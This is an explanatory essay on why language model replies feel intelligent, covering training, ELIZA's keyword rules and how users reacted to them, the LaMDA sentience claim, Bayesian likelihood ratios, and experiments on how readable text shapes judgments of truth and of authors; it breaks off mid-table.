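# Why the outputs of language models feel intelligent, and whether that feeling is evidence about the models

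## The question, and what would count as evidence

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Everyday chat assistants are language models with further training, and their replies feel intelligent to many people who talk with them. This feeling often persists even in people who know how the replies are produced. Psychologists can study where the feeling comes from, but whether it is evidence about the model, and if so of what, is a separate question.

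In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) print a reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an assistant made by their employer, Anthropic, to the question of why humans crave sugar. Claude explains that ripe fruit gave quick energy when calories were scarce, and that a sweet taste meant a plant was probably safe to eat. It then describes the role of dopamine and the mismatch between bodies adapted to occasional fruit and honey and a world full of cheap sugar, and ends by saying that moderation takes effort because it means working against old instincts. The answer is good, and a biology teacher might have given it, even with the same pronouns. Claude writes "our ancestors", "our bodies" and "our biology", although it has no body and no ancestors.

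In the usual account, engineers make such a system by having a network guess the next word in an enormous pile of documents and adjusting its numerical weights according to how wrong the guesses were. They then train it further to behave as an assistant. This does not sound like a way of making something that understands why people crave sugar, but the reply reads as if it came from someone who does. How puzzling this is depends on what the training makes likely.

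### From prediction to an assistant

The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "Once upon a time", for example, the word "there" gets a very high probability. A program then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating these steps hundreds of times for a long reply.

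The weights that determine those probabilities come mostly from a first stage called pre-training. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network gets a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token, which is held back. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token and sends an error signal back through the network to change its weights. In the standard form, the error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the actual token. The error is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and about 6.9 (with natural logarithms) when *p* is one in a thousand. Over many billions of these corrections, the weights move towards values that make human writing most probable. The error depends only on *p*, regardless of how the network arrived at it.

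Training models to predict text predates the current language models. Mahowald and colleagues show how several generations of these models continued the opening "The meaning of life is". A model that had only counted three-word sequences in *Moby-Dick* produced incoherent text about Ahab. A recurrent network, the leading design of the mid-2010s, produced a few phrases but became incoherent before the sentence ended. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that did not quite make sense, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 each wrote a passage that a person might have written. Only GPT-4, which they used through ChatGPT, was clearly an assistant model. Most of the improvement in coherence came earlier, from better networks and far more text.

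A language model that has only been pre-trained continues documents rather than answering people. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would follow "if this was text on a random webpage". InstructGPT, the same model after assistant training, returned a couple of lines about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home.

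OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the steps in between. Paid labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the company trained GPT-3 on them. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two outputs a labeler would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. All this used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pre-training, and OpenAI thought it mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. Even so, labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training methods have changed since 2022, but the order of the stages has not. Marks and colleagues write that Claude was first trained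 on prediction, and then on dialogues in which the developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses.

Both stages of training push the text towards what people write and what people like to read. Much human writing about cravings mentions "our ancestors", so a network that predicts human writing well will give that phrase a high probability there. Labelers like clear, friendly, apt answers, and the second stage makes such answers more frequent. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the same work, the company does train Claude to chat conversationally and respond warmly, but this is only part of why it seems human. Marks and colleagues attribute the rest to pre-training. A network that has learned to continue novels, speeches and forum threads has learned to write in the voices of many characters, or personas. Assistant training selects and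 refines one of them, and it keeps human habits because most of the characters in the source text were human. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business once told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Training accounts for the sentence about the blazer, as it accounts for "our bodies", so no one needs to suppose that Claude believed in the blazer. But training does not explain what went on in the network when the reply got the facts about glucose right. Many people mistakenly treat the claim that the model is *just* predicting the next token as an account of how it does so. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why we should stop at that description, when we could say that the model only multiplies matrices. Someone who prefers to speak of token prediction does so because the training objective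 makes it the more informative description, and the same sort of reason may favour a description at a higher level again. We know from the objective what the engineers optimised the network for, but we still have to find out how it succeeds.

### Competence, shared processing, experience

Familiarity here means a reader's impression that a text comes from a kind of intelligence they know. People who have this impression will say that the model "understands", which can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

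The most modest claim is that the model is competent, meaning that it reliably succeeds at a kind of task, including instances it has not met before. One good reply about sugar is weak evidence of this. Explanations of why people like sweet things are all over the web, and Mahowald and colleagues warn against relying on single examples or on test questions that were in the training data. A better test would be a series of questions whose answers nobody has written down, such as what an animal with a very different diet should crave.

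A stronger claim, that of shared processing, is that the model reaches its outputs by steps or representations like those of people. A system can be competent without this similarity. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies better than any schoolchild, but its method is very different from the one children learn in school.

Experience, the capacity to feel or be conscious, is a separate property. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) defines a conscious system as one with feelings or sensations from its own perspective, so that there is something it is like to be that system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's attributions of mind tend to fall along two dimensions, agency (planning, self-control, communication) and experience (pain, pleasure, hunger), and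 that people can credit a system with agency without having to conclude that it feels.

Even if language models were shown to process language as people do, that would be evidence of experience only on some theories of consciousness. Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material, so for them a close match in processing would be substantial evidence. Others hold that consciousness depends on living tissue, metabolism or some other property of organisms, and they could accept the match and still deny that the model feels anything. There is no agreed theory to decide between them. How much a finding about a model's processing changes readers' views on whether it has experiences therefore depends on what they already think consciousness is.

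### From good language to good thought

Two kinds of competence need to be separated, because a text shows one much more readily than the other. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world. A speaker uses formal competence to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", making the verb agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun "bedroom". Formal competence also covers oddities, such as English allowing "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of who is where in a story, and judging what the other person wants.

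One of their examples shows the difference between handling a construction's form and being able to use it. Language models had learned to handle the construction "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but they could have trouble inferring from it that the semantics is better when told that the syntax is.

The original paper separates formal from functional competence because human brains appear to handle the two in different networks. *Large Language Models* (2023), an essay on what it means for a model to understand, finds the distinction useful whether or not one accepts that reason for it. Whether the models themselves have separate mechanisms for the two is an open question, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for them in the models' internals. The original paper judged formal competence in English to be near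 human level and functional competence to be patchy, but that judgment concerned GPT-4 and earlier models and should not be applied to the models of 2026.

The paper's diagnosis of a common habit has lasted. When we hear a sentence, we assume that a thinking person produced it, and we then easily infer that whatever is good at language must be good at thought. Mahowald and colleagues call this inference a fallacy. They also describe its contrapositive, that whatever is bad at thought must be bad at language, and find it among critics who conclude from a model's reasoning errors that it is also a bad model of language.

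Kyle Mahowald and Anna Ivanova, the paper's two lead authors, had made the case for general readers in The Conversation. Given an opening about peanut butter and pineapples, GPT-3 wrote that the two are a great combination whose sweet and savoury flavours complement each other. A person who wrote this would probably have tried it. Given an opening on why peanut butter and feathers taste great together, GPT-3 continued just as fluently, describing a nutty flavour in both and a creaminess that offsets the feather's texture. GPT-3 is an old model and the second opening invites nonsense, so these examples are little evidence of what a current assistant can do. But they show that prose can stay fluent when it stops making sense, and a reader who judges by the fluency will miss the change. Judging by fluency also harms people, since listeners often take those with a foreign accent or a stutter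 to be less intelligent than they are.

Freire and colleagues trace this habit to Descartes, who thought that the apt use of words was the only reliable outward sign of thought. He granted that one could build a machine to utter particular words when prodded, but held that no machine could reply suitably to the endless variety of things people can say to it. For nearly four centuries no machine proved him wrong, and his rule came to seem like a law. Language models do produce apt and varied replies, so either the rule has now failed or the models think.

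We can't decide between these by calling the inference a fallacy, because that establishes only that good language does not guarantee good thought. Smoke does not guarantee fire either, but it is still excellent evidence of fire. The useful question is how much seeing the language raises the probability of thought.

### The likelihood ratio

There is a standard way to put this. Shiller and colleagues, who use it to weigh evidence of consciousness in animals and machines, state it in general form: an observation D favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that D is more probable if the one is true than if the other is. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

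$$\frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds on H after the observation are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 100 can persuade someone who doubted H. If the ratio is near 1, the odds barely change, however striking the observation felt.

Here is an example, in which all the figures are invented. Let H be the claim that a system shares the processing of people, and D the observation that it talks fluently. Suppose that before hearing it talk we give H a probability of 0.3, and that a system with shared processing would talk fluently with probability 0.95. Suppose also that Descartes was nearly right, and a system without shared processing would manage it with probability 0.01. Then

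$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.7} \approx 0.98$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 300 share our processing, and 285 of those talk fluently. Of the other 700, only 7 talk fluently. A fluent talker picked at random from the group is almost certainly one of the 285.

The result changes if systems without shared processing also talk fluently with probability 0.90, because developers have trained them on a vast amount of human text and then on human preferences. The number of fluent talkers without shared processing rises from seven to 630. Of the 915 fluent talkers, 285 now have shared processing, a probability of about 0.31. The likelihood ratio falls from 95 to about 1.06, and fluent talk, which looked conclusive before, raises the probability of shared processing by only about one percentage point.

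The second result is not evidence *against* shared processing. Someone who began with a probability of 0.8 would end at 0.81. Training on human text removes a reason to believe in shared processing but adds no reason to doubt it, so each person is left with roughly their prior. Where to set a prior is also contentious. Shiller and colleagues give every system they assess the same prior probability of consciousness, one in six, and advise readers to trust the direction and strength of the evidence more than the final probabilities.

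The number that changed is the false-positive rate, the probability of the observation when the claim is false. The dispute over fluent machines is largely about this rate. Shanahan (2022) observes in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better the models get at mimicking human language, the more prone we are to see them as more human-like than they are, and he recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how they work. Applied to the example, his advice is a reminder not to use a rate of 0.01 out of habit when the case calls for a higher one.

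Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that what a thing's behaviour is evidence for depends on its history. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, you may reasonably take it to be conscious. If a robot designed to mimic human behaviour greets you in the same way, you may not, because its makers wanted the greeting and would have got it whether or not the robot was conscious. On this argument, behaviour that suggests experience would be common in such robots even if they had none.

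*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that we have no direct access to other people's experience either, and judge it by how they behave. If we discount the same behaviour in a perfect mimic, we must appeal to something outside the interaction, which would also undermine our confidence that other people are conscious. The appeal does go outside the interaction, but that is not clearly a fault. A signature on a cheque is good evidence of who signed it until we learn that a forger has been practising it, even though the ink looks the same before and after. We have no similar reason to doubt the evidence of other people's behaviour, because they came about as we did and are built as we are.

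Others think the false-positive rate must be low, because no shallow method could produce such outputs. In one version of this argument, Marks and colleagues say that a network needs some grasp of the multiplication algorithm to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 correctly, and needs the rules of chess to continue a variety of chess games, so accurate prediction demands rich cognitive patterns. Older predictors support this view. Training on human text pushes a network to sound human, but the recurrent network was trained under the same pressure and wrote gibberish. A network needs a capable mechanism to succeed, and the rate could be 0.90 only if capable mechanisms unlike ours were easy to find.

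But a method can be deep and effective without being the one humans use. There is more than one way to multiply 347 by 28, for example. The false-positive rate for shared processing covers every method that differs from ours, not just the shallow ones. Ruling out shallow tricks is therefore a good argument for competence, but it supports shared processing only to the extent that effective methods tend to be the human ones, which the output can't show. The mimicry argument doesn't settle whether processing is shared either, because a mimic might produce its imitation the way we produce the original. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) allows that research could find that an AI agent's imitation of people relies on mechanisms functionally equivalent to those in human brains.

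The false-positive rate also varies with what the model writes. It is high for a courteous greeting on any view. It is lower for a correct answer to a problem that appeared nowhere in the training text, at least as evidence of competence. It might also be lower for a pattern of errors that people make too, as evidence of shared processing.

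## ELIZA and the people who felt understood by it

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. He published its rules, so we know exactly how it produced its replies, unlike most systems that seem to understand. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot* describes it as the first program designed explicitly for interactions with humans. Users typed sentences on a typewriter linked to a distant computer, which typed its replies on the same machine. A separate file of rules, called the script, determined the kind of conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, produced replies roughly like those of a Carl Rogers-style psychotherapist, who mostly reflects patients' words back to them.

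*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a conversation that Weizenbaum called typical. The user complains that men are all alike, then mentions a boyfriend, depression and a wish to get along better with their mother. When the user writes "My mother takes care of me", the program prints "Who else in your family takes care of you". This reads like a question from someone who has been listening and has realized that other family members might take care of the user too.

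### How the program made a reply

The program first read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried had about 50 keywords. Keywords could carry a rank, and the highest-ranking one in the sentence determined which rules the program tried. In the script at the end of Weizenbaum's *ELIZA*, "my" is the only word in "My mother takes care of me" that has reply rules. The dictionary also includes "mother", but only with a tag that marks it as a family word. It doesn't include "takes", "care" or "of".

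In the same pass, the program swapped pronouns regardless of context, turning "my mother takes care of me" into "your mother takes care of you".

Next it tried to fit the sentence to a template. The first template under "my" is `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`, where each zero stands for any number of words, including none, and `/FAMILY` for any word with the family tag. The sentence fits, and the template cuts it into five parts:

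| Part | What the template allows | What the sentence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any words | nothing |
| 2 | "your" | your |
| 3 | any words | nothing |
| 4 | a family word | mother |
| 5 | any words | takes care of you |

This template has four reply patterns, which the program used in turn to avoid repeating itself. It had used the first, "Tell me more about your family", to answer the user's previous sentence, about learning to get along with "my mother". This time it used the second, "Who else in your family" followed by part 5, and filled in "takes care of you". When the user answered "My father", the third pattern produced "Your father". The program used the fourth, "What else comes to mind when you think of your" followed by part 4, when the user mentioned the father again a few lines later.

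None of these steps depends on what the words mean. The same rules would have turned "My mother glorps the fence" into "Who else in your family glorps the fence", and "My mother died last week" into "Who else in your family died last week".

When a sentence contained no keyword, the program typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or used a reply from a small memory. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, the program also made a second reply from the sentence and stored it in that memory. This explains an impressive moment in the printed conversation. The user says that their father is afraid of everybody, and then adds the single word "Bullies". The program replies with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". "Bullies" matched no keyword, so the program used the oldest reply in its memory, which happened to read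 as if a therapist had connected the frightened father to a bullying boyfriend.

The published conversation seems to be a fair sample of what the code could do. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how enthusiasts took the original program, recovered from Weizenbaum's archives, and got it running again on the MIT operating system it was written for. With the 1966 script, the program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

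The replies contain some insight, but it is Weizenbaum's. He ranked "everybody" above "I", so that "I know everybody laughed at me" would prompt ELIZA to ask who in particular the user had in mind. He reasoned that people who talk about "everybody" or "always" usually mean some specific person or event. That is a good observation about people, and Weizenbaum himself said it was not entirely true that the script contained no information about the world. A user who sensed an intelligent person behind that question was partly right, although that person had done the thinking before the conversation began.

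### What Weizenbaum saw

There is much less evidence about how people reacted to ELIZA than the fame of the story suggests. Weizenbaum devotes one sentence of his 1966 paper to these reactions, writing that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He does not say how many, or what he had told them beforehand.

Weizenbaum told the story of the secretary a year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). She had watched him work on the program for a long time, he says, and knew she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after a few sentences she turned round and asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding". He made a much stronger claim in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), writing that he had not realised that very short exposure to a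 simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The secretary's request is poor evidence of a delusion. Weizenbaum doesn't report that he asked her what the program understood, or that she said anything about it. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. In likelihood-ratio terms, she might well have asked her employer to stop reading over her shoulder whether or not she felt understood. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that his tone in telling the story made the secretary look stupid, when she thought the story was about a person who needed an outlet for her feelings.

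Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes experiments in which subjects aren't told whether a person or a program is replying, and the program is degraded step by step to find when they stop believing in it. Other subjects would know it was a machine, and the experimenter would find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that ELIZA was meant as a platform for this kind of research and became known as a chatbot by accident. But Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. A psychiatric research group at Massachusetts General Hospital did have subjects use ELIZA, mainly to study how two parties communicate, and mentioned disputes over the machine's alleged intelligence as a possible distraction from that work. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel studied how such programs gave people the feeling of an authentic conversation, but he never published his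 research.

According to Weizenbaum, first-time users of DOCTOR were also told to imagine having a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend that a psychiatrist was answering, and never to step out of that role. When someone did step out of it, the replies quickly got worse. Some of what looked like belief may therefore have been play, or politeness towards the experimenter.

Weizenbaum's reports show that a program using a few dozen keywords could give some people a strong impression of being understood, and some judges in recent Turing tests have still taken ELIZA for a person. But we can't tell from his reports how common the impression was in the 1960s, how long it lasted, or how many of the people who had it would have said, if asked, that the machine understood them.

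### Why so little was enough

Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can appear to know nothing. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats", you assume the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The same reply from a travel agent would suggest ignorance. A program with no knowledge needs one of the few settings in which ignorance looks like technique.

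Weizenbaum points out that the speaker assumes the conversation partner has a hidden purpose, then credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning to keep the sense of being heard. An odd reply may even improve the partner's image, because the speaker invents a deeper reason for it. The image collapses only when the speaker has to make too many excuses. In the printed conversation, the user tells the program that it is not very aggressive, that it doesn't argue, and finally that it must be afraid, and so gives a character to a machine that rearranges the user's sentences. Weizenbaum later wrote that, except in the last reply, any continuity a reader sees in the dialogue is illusory, because every other reply responds only to the sentence just before it.

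In *The Second Self* (1984), the sociologist Sherry Turkle describes users who deliberately protected the illusion by avoiding questions they knew would make ELIZA produce nonsense. But people usually supply the meaning without intending to. Shrager stresses that the illusion requires no abnormal error, because people interpret what they hear all the time and could not hold a conversation otherwise. We fill in a friend's missing words on a bad telephone line in the same way, though in that case we are usually right. Ordinary interpretation seems a better description of what ELIZA's users were doing than Weizenbaum's talk of delusion.

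People begin to treat conversation as a sign of an agent in infancy. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, describe an experiment in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur. The adult spoke ordinary words, and the box answered with beeps that varied somewhat as speech does. The box resembled no person or animal the infants knew. When it then turned left or right, the infants looked the same way, as they do when a person turns but not when an inanimate object does. In related experiments, back-and-forth exchanges that did not resemble conversation were a weaker cue. The experiment shows that conversational turn-taking, which ELIZA did in English, can lead infants to treat an unfamiliar object as something that can look at the world, though it doesn't show that they thought the box understood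 the adult.

A popular explanation of this readiness is evolutionary. Someone who mistakes a rustle in the grass for a lion loses very little, but missing a real lion can be fatal, so selection would favour people who detect too many agents. This is plausible but hard to test directly. An experiment that Reinecke and colleagues cite in support of it suggests that people's expectations matter more than any innate tendency to detect agents. Participants searched for other beings in a virtual forest that contained none. They reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but what the researchers had told them about the chance of meeting one, either 5% or 95%, had a larger effect. Weizenbaum's subjects were closer to the 95% group, because they had been told to imagine a psychiatrist.

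*On Seeing Human* (2007), by the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, proposes three factors that make people more or less likely to see human qualities in things. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. This is the richest knowledge of minds we have, and a thing that resembles us in some way will call it up. The second is the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do, which the paper calls effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, so lonely people should be more inclined to see human qualities in things. All three apply to DOCTOR, which typed English sentences, gave no sign of how it chose them, and offered unlimited attention. But the theory explains when people see a mind, not when they are right to. The same factors are at work when we attribute thoughts to other people, so their presence doesn't show that the attribution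 is wrong.

People can also behave socially towards a machine without believing anything unusual about it. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford asked experienced computer users to take a lesson on a computer and then rate how well it had taught them. Some rated it on the same computer, and others did so elsewhere, such as on a second computer. Those who answered on the teaching computer gave it higher ratings, much as people are kinder when a colleague asks them in person how a talk went. Afterwards they denied that they would be polite to a computer. From this and similar experiments, Nass concluded that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, even when they know that no one is there.

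That finding may no longer hold. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), where CASA stands for "computers are social actors", Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment three decades later and found no such effect. She suggests that people may treat technology as a social actor only while it is new to them. If so, reactions from 1966, when hardly anyone had typed to a computer, are a poor guide to how people react to a familiar one. Chat assistants may keep their effect even as they become familiar, because they answer in conversation and desktop computers don't. Either way, politeness and requests for privacy are weak evidence of what a person believes about the machine.

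### The engineer and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, stated plainly that he believed LaMDA, a language model the company was developing for dialogue, was sentient. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness persuaded him. Google and the scientific community rejected the claim.

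Lemoine knew what LaMDA was, so whatever convinced him can persist despite a professional's knowledge of the technology. His expectations may have contributed. Reinecke and colleagues point to one of his questions, in which he told the model that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A network trained to continue dialogues will probably agree, because people in most dialogues go along with such invitations. A "yes" was therefore likely whether or not the model felt anything, so this kind of interview could not have shown whether it did.

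Weizenbaum's papers of the 1960s mention users who were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but none who knew it was a program and still held that it had feelings. Lemoine knew he was talking to a program, and he inferred that it could feel from what it could discuss. Chiarella and colleagues propose that people often make this inference. In what they call a gate effect, people readily credit a system with experience once it shows signs of language and reflection, and discount other evidence when those signs are missing. Octopuses solve problems and learn to seek out pain relief, and fish will trade one want against another, but people are reluctant to credit animals like these with consciousness. The gate effect is a hypothesis based on separate studies of animals and machines, and a direct test would have to vary the cues within one experiment. If it is right, eloquence is a poor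 measure of feeling, because people who rely on it can see feeling where there is none and miss it in animals that have it.

### What ELIZA proves

ELIZA shows that a program can give a strong impression of understanding while doing little more than matching keywords. Anyone who argues that a program must understand because it feels as if it does has to explain why the same argument fails for ELIZA.

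Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would also stop people from finding it intelligent. He opened his 1966 paper with the saying that to explain is to explain away, and predicted that a reader who had seen the rules would move the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. He had already passed on a similar remark by Marvin Minsky in a short 1962 article, quoted by Shrager, about a program that played the board game gomoku. Minsky had said that people find behaviour intelligent as long as they don't understand how it comes about, and call it merely mechanical once they do.

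This disappointment is a bad test of intelligence, because a complete account of how a human brain produces a sentence would also be a list of procedures, and it would no doubt disappoint some readers too. The better evidence against ELIZA is that its rules produce the same kind of reply whether the user's mother takes care of someone or glorps a fence. Weizenbaum offered a better test than his remark about the shelf when he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA discarded almost everything it received, so if a user said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, it could not detect the apparent contradiction.

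People now use the name "ELIZA effect" for the habit of reading more understanding into a computer's words than is warranted. Calling a reaction to a language model the ELIZA effect therefore assumes that the model does not understand. ELIZA shows that a program can seem to understand when it doesn't, but this doesn't settle whether a language model understands. Similarly, a hill on Mars looks like a face in photographs, but that doesn't mean everything that looks like a face is an illusion. People needed better pictures of the hill to find out what it was. The equivalent for a language model is to test whether its replies change when the meaning changes, and whether it can draw conclusions that nobody has written down for it. ELIZA's design guarantees that it fails both tests, while a network with billions of adjusted weights might pass or fail them.

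## Text that reads easily and is taken for competent

ELIZA's replies were a line long, and its users supplied most of the meaning. A current assistant writes whole paragraphs that take very little effort to follow, which gives readers another reason to think well of whatever produced them. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easy something feels to take in. "Ease of reading" is a clearer name here, because "fluency" usually describes the text rather than the reader's experience. A well-written page in tiny grey print is fluent but hard to read.

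People judge a text partly by how easy it is to read. They are somewhat more inclined to believe a sentence that reads easily, and they may also think its author more able. The evidence for both effects predates today's chat assistants, and some of it has held up better than the rest.

### Ease and truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen and asked whether each was true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, but the students judged the easily legible statements true significantly more often than chance would predict, and the fainter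 ones about as often as chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

That conclusion now looks too broad. The effect of print colour on judgments of truth was small from the start, about an eighth of a standard deviation. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies modelled on a later colour experiment, in which a sudden switch from faint to clear print had made statements seem truer. Their participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading, but neither the contrast nor the switch affected what people judged to be true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of colour looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

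Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effects have been studied much more. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, gathered 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, of people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they see them again. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, compared repetition directly with print contrast. They used paraphrases so that only the meaning was repeated. A participant might first read that Gulliver's second voyage led to Brobdingnag, and later read the same claim with different wording and sentence order. Repetition affected whether people thought a statement was true more than contrast did, while contrast had the larger effect on whether they thought it looked attractive.

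Vogel and colleagues distinguish perceptual ease, which comes from how a text looks, from conceptual ease, which comes from how easily readers grasp its meaning. A chat assistant's prose mostly offers conceptual ease, through familiar words and sentences in the expected order. The colour experiments tested perceptual ease, so their failure matters less here. The evidence from repetition doesn't apply directly either, because readers have already met a repeated claim, while a well-written claim may still be new to them.

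### Long words and clever authors

Experiments on word choice are closer to the case of a chat assistant, because readers judge an author by the prose. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether this works.

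He took extracts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable entry in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A milder version replaced every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score between −7 and 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the fully altered versions −2.1.

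Using a thesaurus this way produces bad prose, so the students may have been marking down misused words. To test this, Oppenheimer took a sociology dissertation abstract that was unusually full of long words and used the thesaurus to replace them with short ones. If mechanical replacement were the problem, students should have rated the author of this version lower too, but they rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on a seven-point scale, against 4.26 for the original.

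He also compared two published translations of the same paragraph of Descartes. Readers of the simpler one rated the author higher, by 0.9 points if they knew he was Descartes and 0.7 if they didn't. Knowing that he was Descartes raised the rating by about 1.7 points, roughly twice as much as the simpler wording did. Readers' beliefs about the source can therefore affect their judgment more than how easily the text reads.

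Two further experiments changed only the print. In the first, students who read an essay in an awkward italic font rated the author's intelligence at 4.04, against 4.50 for those who read it in Times New Roman. In the second, Oppenheimer printed some copies of an essay on a printer that was low on toner. Readers of these streaky copies rated the author higher, at 5.0, than readers of clean copies did, at 4.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that the readers could easily see why the streaky page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

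If he is right, ease of reading affects how readers judge an author only while they have no other explanation for that ease. People who know that developers train assistants to write clearly have another explanation, so they could discount the clarity in the same way, perhaps too much. But the toner experiment had only 27 students, so it is weak evidence for a prediction about millions of users.

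The other results are also weaker than their fame suggests. For the first experiment, Oppenheimer reports F(2, 70) = 2.46 as significant at the 5% level, but that value corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The simple correlation between complexity and ratings does pass the threshold. The font result passes only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences opposite to the predicted direction. The participants were all Stanford students, who could understand the long words, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiments. Together, the experiments make it likely that needlessly difficult text hurts an author's image, but they don't show by how much.

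### A translation that kept less of the original

In all of Oppenheimer's experiments, readers had only the text itself to judge. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) also gave readers the original to check it against. They recruited 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to try a translation system called TransLingo. Each participant pressed a button to translate an English text into Chinese and back into English, then saw all three versions side by side.

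TransLingo did not translate anything, because the research team had prepared the texts in advance so that everyone in a group saw the same ones. Some participants got two simple stories written by ChatGPT, about things like villages and flowers. Others got two passages from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius' *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each text had two possible "translations". One was a paraphrase by ChatGPT, meant mainly to be easy to read. The other was the same paraphrase after a researcher had revised it to put back what ChatGPT had simplified or left out.

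The easier versions kept much less of the original wording than the faithful ones. The team divided the number of content words shared by the source and the output by the number that occur in either. The easier version scored 0.38 for the stories and 0.14 for Aurelius, while the faithful one scored 0.71 and 0.45. This measure counts every synonym as a loss, so it exaggerates how much meaning disappeared, but two other measures, designed to capture meaning and translation quality, gave the same ranking.

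Participants rated the quality of the translation compared with the original, and then rated the system:

| Average rating | Stories, easier version | Stories, faithful version | Aurelius, easier version | Aurelius, faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |
| System's intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.81 | 6.21 | 5.64 | 5.54 |
| Its humanlikeness (0 to 10) | 5.77 | 6.82 | 6.22 | 5.72 |
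| Trust in its translations (0 to 10) | 6.70 | 7.43 | 6.73 | 6.57 |

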